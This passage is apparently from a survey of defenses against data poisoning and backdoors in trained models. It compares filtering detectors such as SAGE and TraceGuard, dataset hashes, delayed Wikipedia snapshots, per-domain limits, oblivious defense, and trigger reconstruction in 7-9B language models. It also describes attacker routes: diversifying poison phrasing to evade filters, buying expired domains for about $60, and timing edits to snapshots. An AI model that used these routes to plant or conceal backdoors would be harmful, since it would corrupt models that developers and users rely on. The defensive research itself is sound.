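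The method also deletes data when there is no attack, removing 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture. An attacker who knows the method can sometimes evade it. For one attack, using two alternative phrasings in the poisoned text lowered recall from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

Li and colleagues also tested the local-density detector and got much worse results than its developers did. Its average recall over the 19 attacks was 7.4%. On a patch attack like the one above, it removed 4.8% of the poisons and 5.0% of the clean data, no better than deleting pairs at random. That test used 100,000 pairs instead of 2.3 million. A model trained on so little data may not have learned features that separate the poisons from clean pairs, but Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The near-perfect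 scores its developers reported may therefore depend on the dataset and the model used to compute the features.

### Starting from a few known poisons

If the defender has already found a few poisons, perhaps while investigating a model that misbehaved, *SAGE* uses them to search for the rest. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar every other image is to each of the 22. An image's score is the two poisons' share of its total similarity, with the closest matches counting most. The defender deletes every image that scores at least one half.

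With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, this method found at least 480 on average in every test of attacks without a trigger. It deleted between 770 and 1,000 images in total. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from about 90% to between 13% and 46% after filtering.

The smallest poisoned fraction in the experiments was 0.25%, or 250 of 100,000 images. *SAGE* removed 126 of the poisons and only 61 clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, even though about half of the poisons remained.

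An image's score depends only on the verified examples, so adding clean data doesn't change it. But the defender has to find the first poisons, and that gets harder as N grows. A defender inspecting random images would need to check about 200 to find two poisons if 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and about 800,000 if 250 of 100 million were. They would also have to recognize the poisons, and *SAGE* cites a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that alter an image slightly and keep its correct label.

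The method also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the known ones. Its developers tested it only on images, and not against attackers who deliberately make their poisons diverse.

The table compares the three detectors in tests with few poisons:

| Detector | Poisons | Poisoned fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local density | about 230 of 2.3 million | 0.01% | Ranked a poison above a clean image 99.86% of the time |
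| TraceGuard, four attacks mixed together | 150 of 100,000 for each attack | 0.15% | Found at least 90% of the poisons for three attacks and 0.7% for the fourth |
| SAGE | 250 of 100,000 | 0.25% | Found 50% of the poisons |

Even the lowest of these fractions is 40 times as high as that of 250 poisons among 100 million examples.

### Controlling where the data comes from

Developers can also make it harder to get poisons into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much access an attacker could get and described two weaknesses.

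The first concerns large image datasets, which curators often publish as lists of links and captions. Each developer downloads the images later. If a website's domain name expires before then, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 someone could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, or 160 times as many as an attacker with 250 poisons needs to place. The same fraction, 0.01%, was enough to plant the banana backdoor.

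The second weakness is in regular snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and many developers train on these copies. An attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot reaches it. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but the snapshot still contains it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way. That is around 400,000 of the more than six million articles in the English edition.

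Both figures describe how much data an attacker could change. They don't show that the resulting attack would work, and Carlini and colleagues didn't poison the datasets. But the figures suggest that an attacker could easily place a few hundred documents.

Carlini and colleagues propose a remedy for each weakness. The curator of a list of links can publish a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) of every image, and developers can then discard any download that doesn't match. Wikipedia can limit its snapshot to edits that have lasted long enough for editors to review them, or copy articles in a random order so that attackers can't time their edits.

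These measures work the same way regardless of how many poisons the attacker has or how large the dataset is. They also don't require anyone to recognize a poison. This is a major advantage against attacks like the one in *Phantom Transfer*, where even a filter with a full description of the attack missed most of the poisons.

However, a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the curator saw it. If the file was already poisoned then, the hash will still match. Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as images that a website has recompressed, so developers lose some good data. A delay helps only where someone checks the content in the meantime. Most web pages have no independent editors, so an attacker can publish a poisoned page and wait for the crawler.

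### Limits on each source

A developer can also limit how many documents any one source contributes. If the limit is five documents per domain, an attacker who wants to place 250 poisoned documents needs 50 domains. The number of domains depends only on the poison count and the limit, not on the size of the training set.

The limit on each domain has to be a number of documents, because a percentage has the same flaw as a bound on the poisoned fraction. In a dataset of 100 million documents, a rule that no domain may supply more than 0.001% of the data allows 1,000 documents from each domain, so the attacker would need only one domain.

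Grouping documents by source could also strengthen other defenses. In partition aggregation, a developer could put all the documents from a domain in the same partition. The certificate would then depend on the number of malicious domains instead of malicious documents. If 250 poisons came from five domains, 11 partitions could be enough to certify an answer, compared with 501 when counting documents. A developer could also apply differential privacy to each domain as a unit. If all 250 poisons were on one domain, k would be 1, and a privacy loss of 0.69 would keep the factor at 2.

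The weak point is the assumption that sources are separate and hard to obtain. At $10 per domain, 50 domains cost $500. On a platform where millions of people publish under one domain, the developer would have to count accounts instead, and an attacker may be able to create many accounts for free. A poisoned page also counts as several sources once other sites copy it.

A strict limit also removes useful data. For example, a limit of five documents per domain would exclude nearly all of Wikipedia. Developers could make exceptions for sites they trust, but those sites would then need another defense, such as delayed snapshots. As N grows, the limit admits pages from new sites but excludes most additional pages from existing ones, so the amount of useful data lost depends on where the new pages come from.

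### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If poisons get through these defenses, the developer may still be able to repair the finished model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that developers can sometimes do this without detecting the backdoor. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

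The idea comes from programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly on most inputs but fails on a few that an attacker chose. To find x + y, the user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The attacker can't predict these random-looking inputs, so the answers are probably right. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

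Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for some input, the defender does the following:

1. Choose two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest. A special sampling method ensures that each one, taken alone, is spread evenly over all possible inputs.
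2. Ask the model for its predictions at those two points.
3. Extend the line through the two predictions to the input of interest.
4. Repeat with new random points, and take the median of the results.

If a backdoor corrupts 1% of all possible inputs, at most about 2% of the pairs include a corrupted prediction, which hardly changes the median. The attacker may know which input the defender cares about, but the defender never queries the model on that input.

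If the true answers follow a simple enough rule, this method turns a small average error into protection for a particular input, which the theorems of robust statistics do not provide. The developer can check the model's average accuracy on a modest number of test examples.

The linear method needs no training data, and the number of times it queries the model depends only on how small a chance of failure the defender wants, not on the size of the training set or the number of poisons. The method loses precision, however, because extending a line magnifies small errors. With d input features, the basic method can guarantee a given maximum error only if the original model's error is at most 1/(20d) of that maximum on nearly all inputs. For example, guaranteeing a house price prediction to within $1,000 from ten features would require an original model accurate to within $5 on nearly all inputs.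 An improved version reduces this loss of precision if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

They have similar results for polynomials and for certain functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. In the yes-or-no case, the defender queries the model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses clean examples to measure how much each one matters, so the attacker's model does not influence the final measurements.

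All of these proofs require the defender to know how the inputs are distributed and what kind of rule the true answers follow. No known rule of this kind describes the next word in a text or the right command for an agent to run. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work for real systems.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues were partly responding to an earlier proof that a model's builder can give it a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. An attacker who only poisons data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to work out.

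The proof relies on the fact that ordinary training learns the attacker's rule from examples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker supplies examples of inputs that should and shouldn't activate it, and training produces a model that recognizes new triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, both the attacker and the defender fail.

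Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the poisoned models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Under this rule, the poisoned models and the defenders' models both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had partly memorized their training examples but had not learned the rule.

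In another experiment, the backdoor used up to ten secret strings and activated only if an input contained all of them. The typical numbers of examples that the attacker and the defender needed never differed by more than about a factor of three.

The number of examples the defender needs therefore depends on the attacker's poison count, not on N. Against 250 poisoned documents, the defender would need about 250 triggered examples, along with ordinary text to show what doesn't activate the backdoor. Repeating the attacker's procedure exactly, however, would mean pretraining the model again, which takes more compute as the dataset grows. Kaneko's defenders only fine-tuned existing models.

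Getting the examples is the main difficulty. If the defender could pick out the 250 poisoned documents in the training data, they could delete them. A defender who can't do that has to collect examples from incidents or deliberate testing, but a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary use produces few incidents. Kaneko also used an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The examples it produced worked as well as perfect ones for one or two strings, but with ten strings most attempts failed.

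The proof also assumes that the attacker's rule affects only the responses in the poisoned examples, so it doesn't cover attackers who optimize the inputs as well. Reconstructing a trigger rule doesn't remove the backdoor, but a developer who knows the rule can block triggered inputs or search the training data for more poisons. They can also observe what the backdoor does and train directly against it, as Souly and colleagues did.

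### The approaches compared

| Approach | Main assumption | Effect of a larger N with the same k | Largest demonstration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Training limits each example's influence and adds noise | The same protection costs less accuracy | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | The bound is useless against 250 poisons at a privacy loss of 2 |
| Local density | Poisons are far from clean data in the model's features | Scores should hold up, but more clean data is deleted | A dataset of up to 12 million pairs | Li and colleagues found almost no benefit on smaller datasets |
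| TraceGuard | Poisons share patterns that public models can reveal | Small groups may fall below its cutoffs | About 590,000 examples | Inconsistent results below 5% poison, and deletions from clean data |
| SAGE | Known poisons resemble the others | Scores stay the same, but the first poisons are harder to find | 100,000 images | Attackers could make their poisons diverse |
| Hashes and delayed snapshots | The data was clean when someone checked it | Protection stays the same | Proposed for web datasets and Wikipedia | No protection against pages that were poisoned from the start |
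| Limits per source | Attackers control few sources | Protection stays the same if the limit is a number of documents | None in the work described above | Domains and accounts are cheap |
| Oblivious Defense | True answers follow a simple, known kind of rule | No effect | Mathematical proofs | No known rule of this kind for language |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The defender has enough triggered examples | No more examples needed, but repeating pretraining costs more | Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Triggered examples are hard to obtain |
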